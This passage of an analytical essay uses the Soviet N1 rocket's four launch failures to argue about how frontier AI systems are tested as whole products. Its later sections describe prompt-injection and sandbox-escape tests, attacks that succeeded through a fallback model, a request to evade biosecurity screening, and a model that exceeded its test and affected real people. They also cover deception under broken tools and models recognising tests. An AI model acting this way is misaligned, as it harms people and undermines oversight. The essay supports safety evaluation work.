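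Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that good parts do not guarantee a safe system. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) treats safety as a property of the whole system and calls high reliability "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". An engine that often fails to start is unreliable, but it may be safe on the ground. KORD's circuits could respond as their designers intended and still bring down the rocket. *System safety engineering* (2014), a review of her book, summarises her view that accidents rarely come from the failure of one component and more often come from several events and unintended interactions among components.

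Leveson (2013) writes in *An Introduction to System Safety* that the explosion of several American Atlas F missiles in their silos was one of the signs that engineers needed a discipline for the safety of whole systems.

Leveson went further in an interview with MIT News, saying that making components very reliable would have only a minor effect on accidents in complex systems. This is too strong for the N1, because most of the 6 per cent loss rate in the illustration above comes from exploding engines. If engines failed a tenth as often, the loss rate would fall to about 0.6 per cent. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by a specialist with more than thirty years in reliability work, accepts that a reliable operation can be unsafe and a safe one unreliable, but similarly maintains from experience that reliability and safety are linked. A better oxygen pump would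 have made Block A safer, though it would have done nothing about the cables.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified technologies by their interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if events follow one another so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time or room to step in. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small faults will now and then combine into a disaster, however careful everyone is. He called such accidents normal because they arise from the nature of the system.

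Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A pump stopped and a relief valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested that the valve had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse because each one adds connections to the system.

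Block A fits Perrow's description closely. An engine could destroy itself in under a hundredth of a second, too fast for anyone on the ground to act, and there was no crew aboard. Unrelated cables ran in the same bundles. A disturbance in the power supply could cause KORD, the safety device, to stop the engines. But if Perrow is right, this supports the N1 argument less than it might seem to, because one firing of the whole stage would reveal only the interactions that happened to occur during that firing, and a system of this kind would have others.

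A major objection to Perrow is that the accidents he calls normal usually had warnings. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins re-examined Three Mile Island in 2001 and concluded that it was a failure of management. A relief valve had stuck open at another American plant eighteen months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake, but the lesson never reached the staff at Three Mile Island. On this view, calling the accident normal excuses the people who could have prevented it.

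The N1 case gives Hopkins considerable support. Engineers had seen the 1,000-hertz interference before the first flight and had watched pumps explode on the test stand. Perrow's defenders can reply that a warning stands out only once people know the outcome. Before the first launch, the rocket and ground equipment had so many unresolved faults that General Kurushin, who commanded the launch site, objected to flying. He relented when he was promised that all of them would be fixed in time. Having so many faults makes it hard to identify the one that matters, but it was also a reason to delay the launch.

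## Which of the four failures a ground firing would have revealed

When Chertok signed the findings on the loss of the first N1 in 1969, he remembered Voskresenskiy's quarrel with Korolev over the test rig. In his memoir, published by NASA, he calls the loss "the logical result of our economizing" on ground testing. Premise 3 is the broader claim that joint effects destroyed the rockets on all four flights, and that firing the whole first stage on the ground would have revealed those effects.

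The evidence that a ground firing would have revealed the failure is strong for the first flight and weaker for the others. The second rocket crashed because one engine exploded, as engines of that type had already done on test stands. The third was brought down by an effect of the engines firing together, but a stage bolted to the ground might not have shown it. The cause of the fourth loss is still disputed.

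### Why a tested stage could not fly

An NK-15 engine could run only once, so engineers would have had to build an extra Block A for the test rig, with tanks, plumbing and wiring, and fit thirty new engines before each further run.

Firing a test stage on the ground is a good way to find design mistakes, because every stage built to the same drawings shares them. If a cable in the test stage picks up interference, the same cable in the flight stage probably will too. But it is a much worse way to find a flaw in one particular engine, since the engines on the rig are not the ones that will fly.

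Chertok wanted to remove this limitation. In 1969, after the second crash, Marshal Nikolay Krylov, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, wrote to the minister in charge of the space industry, criticising how the industry tested rockets. Chertok and Melnikov, an engine specialist, wanted Mishin's bureau to reply by promising to develop reusable engines and build a rig for Block A. They also wanted engineers to fire each of the four lower stages before assembling another rocket. Okhapkin, who chaired the discussion in Mishin's absence, settled for a list of repairs.

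The bureau planned to introduce reusable engines, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Third time is not charm for the N1*, but only from the fifth launch, which never took place.

### February 1969: two broken pipes and a fire

A third of a second after the first N1 lifted off, its engine control system, KORD, wrongly registered an electrical disturbance near engine No. 12 as a pump spinning too fast. It shut down that engine and No. 24 opposite it, but the rocket could still fly without them.

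RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight*, by Anatoly Zak, follows Chertok's account of the fire. Six seconds into the flight, vibration broke a pipe to a gas pressure sensor on engine No. 2. At 25 seconds, a pipe to a fuel pressure sensor also broke. Oxygen-rich gas at 340 °C escaped from the first pipe and kerosene sprayed from the second, and at 55 seconds the mixture caught fire in the tail of Block A.

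By 68 seconds the flames had burned through the insulation of power cables that shared bundles with KORD's wiring. Current from the generator reached KORD's inputs at 25 volts, 10 more than they could tolerate, and at 68.7 seconds KORD shut down all 28 remaining engines. The rocket hit the steppe 52 kilometres from the pad.

Mishin had blamed the generators before he left the launch bunker, because he could think of nothing else that would stop 28 engines at once. Another early theory was that exhaust had burst into the tail through holes in the heat shield, since caps for these holes seemed to be missing from the wreckage. Telemetry and laboratory experiments led the investigators to the cables and pipes instead.

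By custom, the chairman of an investigation had each suspect investigate himself, so Chertok led the inquiry into KORD, which his own organisation had built. Although this gave him an interest in clearing the system, his group concluded that KORD had wrongly shut down every engine, and he presented this finding to the programme's technical leaders on 7 March.

Besides separating the cables and removing one of KORD's triggers, the engineers wrapped the engines in asbestos blankets and protected KORD's power circuits. These measures would help the rocket survive a fire. Chertok's list of repairs includes nothing to stop the sensor pipes from breaking, and the engineers increased the number of sensors on each engine to 16.

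A ground firing would very probably have revealed this chain of faults. The explosive cartridges that disturbed KORD's wiring had to go off whenever the engines started, so they would have gone off on a test rig too. The first pipe broke just after liftoff, and noise reflected from the ground would probably have shaken a stage on a rig at least as hard. Even if nothing had caught fire, engineers inspecting the stage afterwards could have found the broken pipes.

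Chertok thought a full-scale rig could have exposed much of what went wrong on the first flight, provided the stage used its normal cables, power sources and control system. If the rig had supplied its own power through its own cables, the firing might have revealed the broken pipes but missed both of KORD's errors. A firing of only ten seconds would have caught the false shutdown of engine No. 12 and perhaps the first broken pipe, but would have ended before the second pipe broke.

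### July 1969: an oxygen pump explodes

The second N1 was already too damaged to reach orbit when it left the pad. About a quarter of a second before liftoff, while the engines were still building thrust, the oxygen pump of engine No. 8 exploded. The blast broke pipes on neighbouring engines, tore off part of the rocket's skirt and started a fire, but the remaining engines lifted the rocket about 200 metres.

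KORD detected abnormal readings from four more engines and shut them down. Within 12 seconds of liftoff, every engine except No. 18 had stopped, and that engine's off-centre thrust tipped the rocket over. It fell on its side onto the pad at 23 seconds. RussianSpaceWeb reports an estimate that up to 85 per cent of the propellant did not detonate. The explosion still wrecked the pad, and repairs lasted until 1972.

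Everyone agreed that the explosion had started in the pump of engine No. 8, but they disagreed about why the pump exploded. Searchers found it melted and mangled from inside, while the other 29 pumps had kept their outward shape.

Kuznetsov and his staff insisted that a foreign object had entered the pump. They suspected a steel diaphragm from one of the pressure sensors. Engineers examined the sensor and broke the diaphragm loose in experiments, but this did not settle the matter.

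Raykov, the engine specialist whom Mishin had sent to Kuybyshev, had another explanation, which he dared to tell only Mishin. The gaps inside the pump were so small that slight play in the bearings, together with parts at the limit of their permitted dimensions, could let the spinning rotor strike the housing. In liquid oxygen, the heat from such a strike would cause an explosion.

Mishin did not press this point with Kuznetsov, because they had jointly cleared the engines for flight. Chertok adds that if the pumps could explode without a foreign object, the flight tests would have had to stop. That gave many people a reason to prefer the foreign-object explanation. When Ustinov asked Glushko, Kuznetsov's rival, what he thought, Glushko replied that he didn't believe in an evil spirit that threw things into pumps.

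Kuznetsov's theory had some support, however. While preparing the third rocket, testers found foreign particles in four of Block A's engines, the largest about 25 millimetres long. But in earlier tests, pumps had taken in nuts and metal shavings without damage. Engineers also fitted filters upstream of the pumps after the second crash, yet official investigators blamed another oxygen pump for the fourth loss. An object that came loose downstream of a filter could still have reached a pump, but Raykov's explanation seems more likely.

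The repairs covered both possibilities. Kuznetsov's bureau was to add filters, enlarge the gaps in the oxygen pumps and reduce the load on their bearings. Other engineers moved instruments away from the engines, installed a Freon fire-suppression system and introduced the 50-second block on emergency engine shutdowns.

As far as anyone could show, the explosion began as an engine defect, not an interaction between parts of the stage. But before the third flight, engineers also worked on a drop in pressure at the pump inlets that they thought could be catastrophic, and the pressure there depends on the stage's tanks and pipes as well as the engine. The rest of the stage may have contributed to the explosion if the pump of engine No. 8 was exposed to conditions in Block A that it would not have met on a single-engine stand. Neither Chertok nor RussianSpaceWeb describes any evidence of this.

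After the explosion, the failure certainly spread through interactions between components. Broken pipes fed a fire, engines shut down one after another, and the rocket fell back onto its launch pad.

A ground firing might not have revealed the bad pump, even though the pump exploded while the rocket was still on the ground. Firing that same stage on a rig would presumably have produced the same explosion, but engineers would have had to fire a different stage with different engines, and those might all have worked.

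The four flights used 120 first-stage engines, and the official investigations blamed exploding or burned-through oxygen pumps in two of them. If, as a rough estimate, each engine had a 1 in 60 chance of such a failure, the chance that all thirty would survive one firing is (59/60)<sup>30</sup>, or about 60 per cent. One firing would then have had about a 40 per cent chance of exposing the weakness, and two firings about 64 per cent.

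These figures are based on only two failures. They may also be too low, because the first three flights ended early and most of the engines never ran for their full planned time.

An explosion on the rig would have confirmed a danger Raykov already knew about. It would also have shown how the damage spread through the stage, which single-engine tests could not show. The programme would have lost the test stage and perhaps the rig, but the stage would have been held down and so could not have fallen onto a launch pad. Officials would have found it harder to clear the rocket for flight after watching one engine destroy a complete stage.

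### June 1971: a roll that the controls could not stop

All thirty engines reached full thrust on the third flight, but the rocket still went out of control. Half a second after liftoff, it began to roll around its long axis. The nozzles meant to prevent this swung to their limit of 45 degrees but could not stop the roll.

Accounts differ on how fast the rocket turned. According to one set of figures on RussianSpaceWeb, it was 145 degrees from its proper position after 14.5 seconds. Chertok gives 8 degrees at that moment and 60 degrees at 50 seconds.

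The gyroscopes that measured the rocket's orientation for the control system reached their limits and locked at 39 seconds. At 47.8 seconds the force of the air began to tear the rocket apart, and the engines stopped at 50.1 seconds, when the block on shutdowns ended. Chertok estimated that without the block, the rocket would have crashed about a kilometre from the pad and exploded with the force of 500 tons of TNT. The block, a repair made after the second flight, had probably saved the remaining pad.

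Investigators first suspected a stray command from the control system. By the next morning, telemetry had shown that the system had been acting to stop the roll. In October 1971, Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, approved the official explanation that the engines had created a powerful turbulent flow beneath the rocket and that equipment sticking out of its base had made the flow uneven. Together these effects twisted the rocket harder than the roll controls could resist.

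A small disturbance could produce the twist. The 24 engines in Block A's outer ring together produced about 3,700 tons of thrust. If every jet leaned 0.1 degrees sideways in the same direction around the ring, the sideways part of the thrust would be 3,700 × sin 0.1°, or about 6.5 tons. Acting 7 metres from the rocket's axis, that force would produce a twist of about 45 ton-metres.

Boris Rabinovich, a Soviet specialist in rocket dynamics, gave a similar figure of around 50 for a deviation of 0.1 degrees. Later in the 1970s, researchers tested a one-fiftieth scale model of the N1 in a wind tunnel, in runs lasting a fraction of a second. They reportedly reproduced a twist equivalent to the roughly 42 ton-metres recorded in flight.

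The first N1 had flown for over a minute without such a roll. The official explanation was that the effect weakened when some engines were off. *The last mystery of Soviet lunar rocket*, a paper Lobanovsky self-published in 2026, cites later research that supports this. That research found that the jets from the 24 outer engines settled into a spiral pattern when all were running. On the first flight, KORD wrongly shut down two of these outer engines, which may have broken up the pattern.

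Vladimir Roshin, the bureau's leading aerodynamics specialist, doubted that his team could have overlooked such a large effect unless later upgrades had changed the shape of the rocket's base. If he was right, a firing in 1968 could have missed the problem, because engineers would have tested the earlier shape. They would have needed to repeat the firing after each major upgrade.

A stage fired on a rig might have reproduced the roll. The roll began after half a second, when the rocket was barely moving, so it did not depend on high speed through the air. The exhaust of thirty engines firing together would also have been present on a rig.

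But a rig surrounds the base of a stage with supports and deflects the exhaust away from the ground, which changes how air flows in around the jets. The clamps also keep the stage from turning, so the twist would appear only as a small extra load on them. The sideways force in the example above is about 6.5 tons, compared with a total thrust of about 4,600 tons. Engineers would have noticed the extra load only if they had fitted instruments to measure twisting, and Roshin's reaction suggests that they did not expect any twisting. The wind tunnel was probably a better and much cheaper way to find this fault.

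For the fourth flight, the bureau replaced the roll nozzles with four small steering engines and made the conical skirt around the rocket's base cylindrical. The rocket then remained stable for almost 107 seconds.

### November 1972: the disputed twelve seconds

The fourth N1 came within about seven seconds of finishing its first-stage burn. The six inner engines shut down as planned at 94.5 seconds to reduce the load on the structure before the stages separated. The 24 outer engines kept running until an explosion in the tail destroyed the rocket just before 107 seconds.

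Popular accounts usually connect these two events, but the official commission reached a different conclusion. Benningfield's (2022) script for the radio programme StarDate describes a shockwave from the shutdown that started a fire. According to Next Spaceflight, a website that lists rocket launches, the abrupt shutdown sent a pressure surge through the pipes, the pipes burst and a fire broke out.

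According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Failed swan song of the Soviet Moon rocket*, the commission found in July 1973 that the oxygen pump of engine No. 4 had burned through and destroyed the engine. The commission was less sure why the pump failed, and the document lists a broken bearing, worn seals that left the forces on the rotor unbalanced, and a broken shaft as possible causes.

The commission had good evidence that the explosion began near engine No. 4. Data from that engine stopped at 106.932 seconds. Data from No. 3, beside it, stopped 0.004 seconds later, and data from No. 22, about 14 metres away on the other side of the base, stopped 0.030 seconds later. Motion sensors also recorded three strong jolts near engine No. 4. Valentin Likhushin, a propulsion expert from another institute, considered the pump the most likely source, partly because pumps of this type had failed before.

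Kuznetsov disagreed, arguing that abruptly removing 900 tons of thrust had sent a surge through the propellant pipes and broken them. Oxygen and kerosene then sprayed onto the inner engines, which were off but still hot, and started a fire that eventually destroyed engine No. 4. His supporters pointed out that the pressure in that engine's combustion chamber had stayed normal until 106.956 seconds, after the first signs of trouble. They also noted that the rocket had run out of Freon shortly before the explosion.

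The chamber pressure is weak evidence, because an exploding pump could disturb other readings before that pressure fell. Kuznetsov's complaint about procedure was stronger. Searchers delivered more wreckage between mid-May and 2 July 1973, the day the commission met to approve its conclusions. Kuznetsov and a colleague walked out because nobody had finished examining the new material. Kuznetsov apparently never signed the findings.

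Both sides had interests to protect. Kuznetsov's bureau belonged to the aviation ministry, and so did the institute of another member who rejected the finding. Most of the N1's other builders belonged to the ministry responsible for rockets. A pump fault would implicate Kuznetsov's engine, while a surge after a planned shutdown would shift much of the blame to the stage's designers.

#### How large the surge could have been

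Kuznetsov was describing water hammer. The Joukowsky formula, named after the Russian scientist Nikolai Zhukovsky, gives the largest possible rise in pressure as density times the speed of sound times the change in flow speed.

Lobanovsky estimates that by this point in the flight the remaining oxygen had warmed almost to its boiling point, where the speed of sound is about 845 metres per second. Its density would have been about 1,090 kilograms per cubic metre. If the oxygen was again flowing at 5 metres per second, an assumed but plausible speed, and stopped at once, the rise would be:

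1,090 × 845 × 5 ≈ 4.6 million pascals

That is about 45 atmospheres, compared with roughly 2.5 in the oxygen tank. A surge of that size could well break a weak joint.

A valve takes time to close, though, and in a short pipe the pressure wave can travel up to the tank and return, lowering the pressure again, before the valve has shut. In a pipe 3 metres long, Lobanovsky's estimate for the inner engines, the round trip takes 2 × 3 ÷ 845 seconds, or about 0.007 seconds. If the valve took a tenth of a second to close, the pressure would rise by only about 3 atmospheres. The formula cannot be used to tell whether the surge was dangerous without knowing how long the valves took to close.

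The delay is a bigger problem for Kuznetsov's explanation. Engine No. 4 exploded more than 12 seconds after the shutdown, and a surge in such short pipes would normally die away much sooner. The surge could have caused the explosion only by leaving damage behind, such as a leak that fed a fire. A delay that long is possible with a fire, since on the first flight about 13 seconds passed between the start of the fire and the loss of the engines. But on the fourth flight the telemetry looked normal until about 106.9 seconds, and Likhushin's evidence included no sign of leaking oxygen or kerosene.

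The commission rejected the idea that vibration from the shutdown had destroyed the rocket, but it told engineers to look for a gentler way to shut down the engines on the next rocket and to replace jointed pipes with welded ones. It seems to have thought Kuznetsov's concerns justified some precautions.

#### A third explanation

Lobanovsky blames pogo, a vibration along a rocket's length that also shakes the liquid in its propellant pipes. This makes the thrust rise and fall, which shakes the rocket harder. He cites Rabinovich, who headed a dynamics laboratory during the Moon programme and reported that the fourth N1 began to vibrate six or seven times a second about 50 seconds into the flight. The vibration's strength rose from 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity at 70 seconds to 0.6 times at the explosion.

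The N1 had dampers to prevent pogo, and three Soviet organisations had calculated that the rocket would be stable. But according to Lobanovsky, only the pipes to the inner engines had dampers. He calculates that the oxygen in the longer outer pipes vibrated 3.5 times a second, exactly half as often as the rocket, and argues that this was enough to build up a destructive vibration.

The match is weaker than it looks because Lobanovsky measured the pipes from a published drawing and estimated the pressure in the pump from two other types of engine. At one end of his range of pressures, the outer pipes would need to be about 7 metres long, which agrees with the drawing, but at the other end they would need to be about 8 metres long, which doesn't. RussianSpaceWeb also reports that the loads on the rocket were lower than engineers had calculated.

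Still, others besides Lobanovsky have suspected vibration. He quotes a letter to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in which Mishin and Kuznetsov attributed the loss to vibration that may have broken pipes and other parts, but he regards the letter as a political compromise between the two designers.

The commission's explanation fits the timing best, although it left open why the pump failed. If it was right, a ground firing would have had the same kind of chance of revealing this fault as the one on the second flight. The firing would also have had to last almost as long as a real launch, because this pump ran for nearly 107 seconds before it failed.

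If Kuznetsov was right, a full-length firing would probably have revealed the problem, provided the inner engines shut down partway through, as they did in flight. The same valves would then have closed on the same pipes. A ground firing would probably not have revealed pogo. That vibration depends on the whole rocket moving freely with its upper stages on top, and a single stage clamped to the ground vibrates differently.

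### What each loss kept hidden

Block A had to run for about 113 seconds, but on each of the first three flights it ran for less than 70. The planned shutdown of the inner engines therefore first happened in November 1972, almost four years after the first launch. No N1 ever started its second stage.

An early failure could also hide another fault. With two engines off, the first rocket may have escaped the roll that destroyed the third. The second rocket exploded too soon to show whether the new protection for KORD's cables would have worked over a full burn. Before the third launch, engineers introduced a gentler shutdown for the outer engines at the end of the burn, but neither the third nor the fourth rocket flew long enough to use it.

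Before the first launch, Mozzhorin's institute had warned that the first N1 had little more than a 1 per cent chance of completing its mission, or 16 per cent under the most optimistic assumptions. Its specialists based these estimates on the record of 30 earlier Soviet missiles and space rockets.

Mozzhorin thought these figures were politically impossible to present. He had the specialists leave out failures caused by poor quality control or mistakes in operation, and the estimate rose to 67 per cent. Even that alarmed the State Commission, and most of its members agreed to rely on personal assurances from the chief designers instead. The new calculation may have left out faults such as a badly made pump. The original calculation was a good warning that something would fail, but it could not identify the pipes, the pump or the roll.

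A rig would also have revealed faults one at a time, because a fire or explosion would have ended a test just as it ended a flight. But engineers could have stopped the engines early, examined the stage in place and tried again without rebuilding a launch pad.

Premise 3 is therefore too broad. Only the first loss was both clearly a joint effect and very likely to show up in a ground firing.

| Flight | Most likely cause | Did it begin as a joint effect? | Would a ground firing have revealed it? |
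|---|---|---|---|
| February 1969 | Sensor pipes broke and a fire damaged cables, which led KORD to shut down the engines | Yes | Very probably, if the stage used its flight wiring, power and controls and ran for about a minute |
| July 1969 | The oxygen pump of engine No. 8 exploded | Probably not, though the damage then spread between parts | Perhaps: roughly a 40 per cent chance in one full-length firing |
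| June 1971 | Exhaust and air flow twisted the rocket harder than its controls could resist | Yes | Doubtful, unless the rig measured twisting forces; a wind tunnel was better suited |
| November 1972 | The oxygen pump of engine No. 4 burned through, according to the commission | Probably not; Kuznetsov blamed a surge after the inner engines shut down | Perhaps, in a full-length firing; probably, if Kuznetsov was right; probably not, if the cause was pogo |

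## What is tested before a frontier AI system is released

The N1 flew without a ground firing of its first stage. Premise 4 is that companies release frontier AI systems without an equivalent test. This is mostly wrong for the products these companies sell under their own names. The leading developers publish long accounts of their testing, and much of it involves more than the model alone. The premise is much closer to the truth for systems that customers build from the models, and for products that have changed in the months after their release.

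Most of the evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. The cards are a good guide to which tests a company ran, but they are less reliable on how much the results prove because the company is describing its own product.

### One model in two products

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards send many flagged queries to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A customer may therefore get work from two different models in one session.

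In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had published scores for both versions of the previous release, and that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack happened while the fallback model was answering. Nobody could have found either effect by examining the main model alone. Anthropic found them by running the product with its safeguards on, which is the kind of test that is missing according to premise 4.

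Anthropic relied more on inference to assess alignment, or how far a model behaves as its developers intend. Before releasing Fable 5 in June, it measured misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5. It then wrote that the level in Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. Anthropic was drawing a conclusion about the whole system from a test of its main part. That inference is fairly safe if the safeguards only block things, but less so if another model takes over halfway through a job.

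### What the developers tested

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on use inside the company, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a wide range of tests on agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a section-by-section commentary, covers the tests in Anthropic's newest card. Sorted by how much of the system was running, the two companies' tests include these:

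| What was running | Anthropic: Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI: GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model | Harmful requests; study of the model's internal workings | Harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into answering them, factual errors |
| The model with tools | Malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads; escapes from a closed test environment | Hidden instructions; a broken search tool; realistic work environments |
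| The product with its filters | Safeguards (for version 5.1, both products on the same benchmark) | Production safeguards, which outside biology testers also examined |
| Many agents together | Probably: Mowshowitz headlines one finding "The Anti-Swarm" | Unintended communication between agents (GPT-6) |
| Use inside the company | Behaviour during pilot use | Simulated internal coding traffic (GPT-6); a section on internal use (both) |

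Several of these tests resemble the email assistant's whole-system test. OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Astra would deceive users when its search tool was broken. It also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the work that employees give to Codex, its coding agent. This simulation is closer to real use than a list of questions, because it is based on tasks that employees wanted done.

Anthropic's biology tests also involved people working with the model. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria told Anthropic that they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Teams also ran into serious operational problems. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic attributes these partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's abilities. Testing the model alone could not have uncovered such problems.

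Both companies also let their own staff use a model before the public can. Anthropic's engineers used version 5.2 for large software migrations during pre-release testing. This exposes the model to real files and tools and to impatient users, although the engineers know the product much better than ordinary customers do.

Google's practice is harder to judge. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) commits the company to detecting when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and to preparing countermeasures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Both documents, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026), are organised around capabilities of the model. The report and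 the model card cover models older than Gemini 4, so they are poor evidence of how Google tested Gemini 4, including whether it did so with tools, filters or other agents.

### How long outside testers had

Before Mythos 5 was released, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents, tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an API, an interface for other programs. In its June summary, METR (2026) reports that these tasks were not hard enough to find the limit of the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgement would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

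For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR API access for ten business days and let it see the model's reasoning. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests were a small supplement to this information. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before publication, as METR (2026) discloses at the top of the September text.

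METR wanted to know how much AI research the model could automate, and a version with fewer restrictions is better for answering that question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to run cybersecurity evaluations, too, without the safeguards that ship with released models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the safeguards used on Fable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Testing without safeguards indicates what an attacker could do after getting past them, but it does not test the product most customers receive.

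Access also depends on the developer. Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of a model's pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, September 2026). The card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on UK AISI's tests.

The best-documented case is a biology assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, which assesses the risk of biological misuse, got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated launch candidates on 6 November, received the final report on 13 November and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio therefore had 18 days in all, but only a week with the updated launch candidates, and OpenAI had four days to act on the final report.

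OpenAI gave SecureBio versions of the same model with different safeguards. One had the full production safeguards. Another had its classifiers switched off. These are separate programs that screen text for dangerous biology, and without them only the model's own training could make it refuse a harmful request. A third version had neither protection. SecureBio asked for help evading the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous biological materials. The versions with production safeguards always refused. But an early version without the classifiers rarely refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time.

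A tester with access only to the finished product would have recorded only refusals on this task and missed that one of the product's two layers of protection had almost stopped working. The N1 argument is mainly about faults that appear only when the parts run together. In this case the combination hid a weak layer, which SecureBio found because it could test the layers both separately and together.

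### What METR thought the evidence could support

A company can run many tests and still not know enough to call its systems safe. Anthropic addressed whether it knows enough about its own models in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears in every context but has gone unnoticed. It says they may be misaligned in certain contexts only, but expects little harm from this.

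That last claim matters most for whole-system testing, because if a model behaves differently in different scaffolds, good results in one are weak evidence about another. Anthropic acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the safeguards and alignment training.

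The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The evidence could support a statement about what the models of July 2026 were able to do, but not much confidence that Anthropic would have noticed a badly misaligned system. A safety case that depends on models' limited abilities gets weaker with each more capable model. METR had made a similar complaint about the February edition in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, where it judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

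Anthropic expanded outside access in October, when it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and desks (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis but could still redact confidential information.

The first results came on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from this second report, to avoid helping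 competitors, so outsiders can only partly check METR's reasoning.

These reviews also show that an AI system's equivalent of a first flight can come before release, when its developer starts using it internally. Anthropic's most capable model in July was Model 2, which it used only internally. The company has a review process for models about to enter internal use, and its Risk Report treats catastrophic harm from customers' use as less likely than catastrophic harm from the company's own use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents already working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) explained that it prefers regular assessments of a whole company to assessments of one model at its public launch. Testing a model just before release would be too late to prevent harm from earlier use inside the company.

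### What usually escapes

Developers can test the products they assemble themselves, but they have much less control over what customers assemble. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the makers of Devin, another company's coding agent. They had already run the new model on an internal benchmark and were putting it into their own harness (another word for scaffold) on launch day. OpenAI was meanwhile updating the harness of its own agent, Codex, so the same model went into at least two scaffolds at once.

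Customers also run their own tests, as companies with early access to Fable 5 did. But customers usually care most about whether the product does the job better, and the Devin team's quoted remarks are about performance. A customer may assume that the developer has tested for safety, even though the developer has never seen the customer's scaffold.

Developers cannot test every arrangement in advance. Suppose a customer can switch on or off any of 20 connectors, such as links to email, a calendar or a payroll database. At one minute per test, a developer could test all 190 pairs of connectors in an afternoon, but testing all 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible combinations would take about two years. With 40 connectors, it would take about two million years. Testers therefore have to choose a sample of combinations, which cannot include any connector that a customer writes after the release.

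Long-lived memory is also hard to test, because it builds up over months of use. An assistant that keeps notes about its user for six months has a prompt that no person wrote or checked, and a tester with ten business days has to invent those notes. A developer could fill a test memory with plausible notes, but real ones contain old mistakes, abandoned plans and other people's emails. The alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card has sections on restrictions, deception, work environments and communication between agents, but none devoted to memory across sessions.

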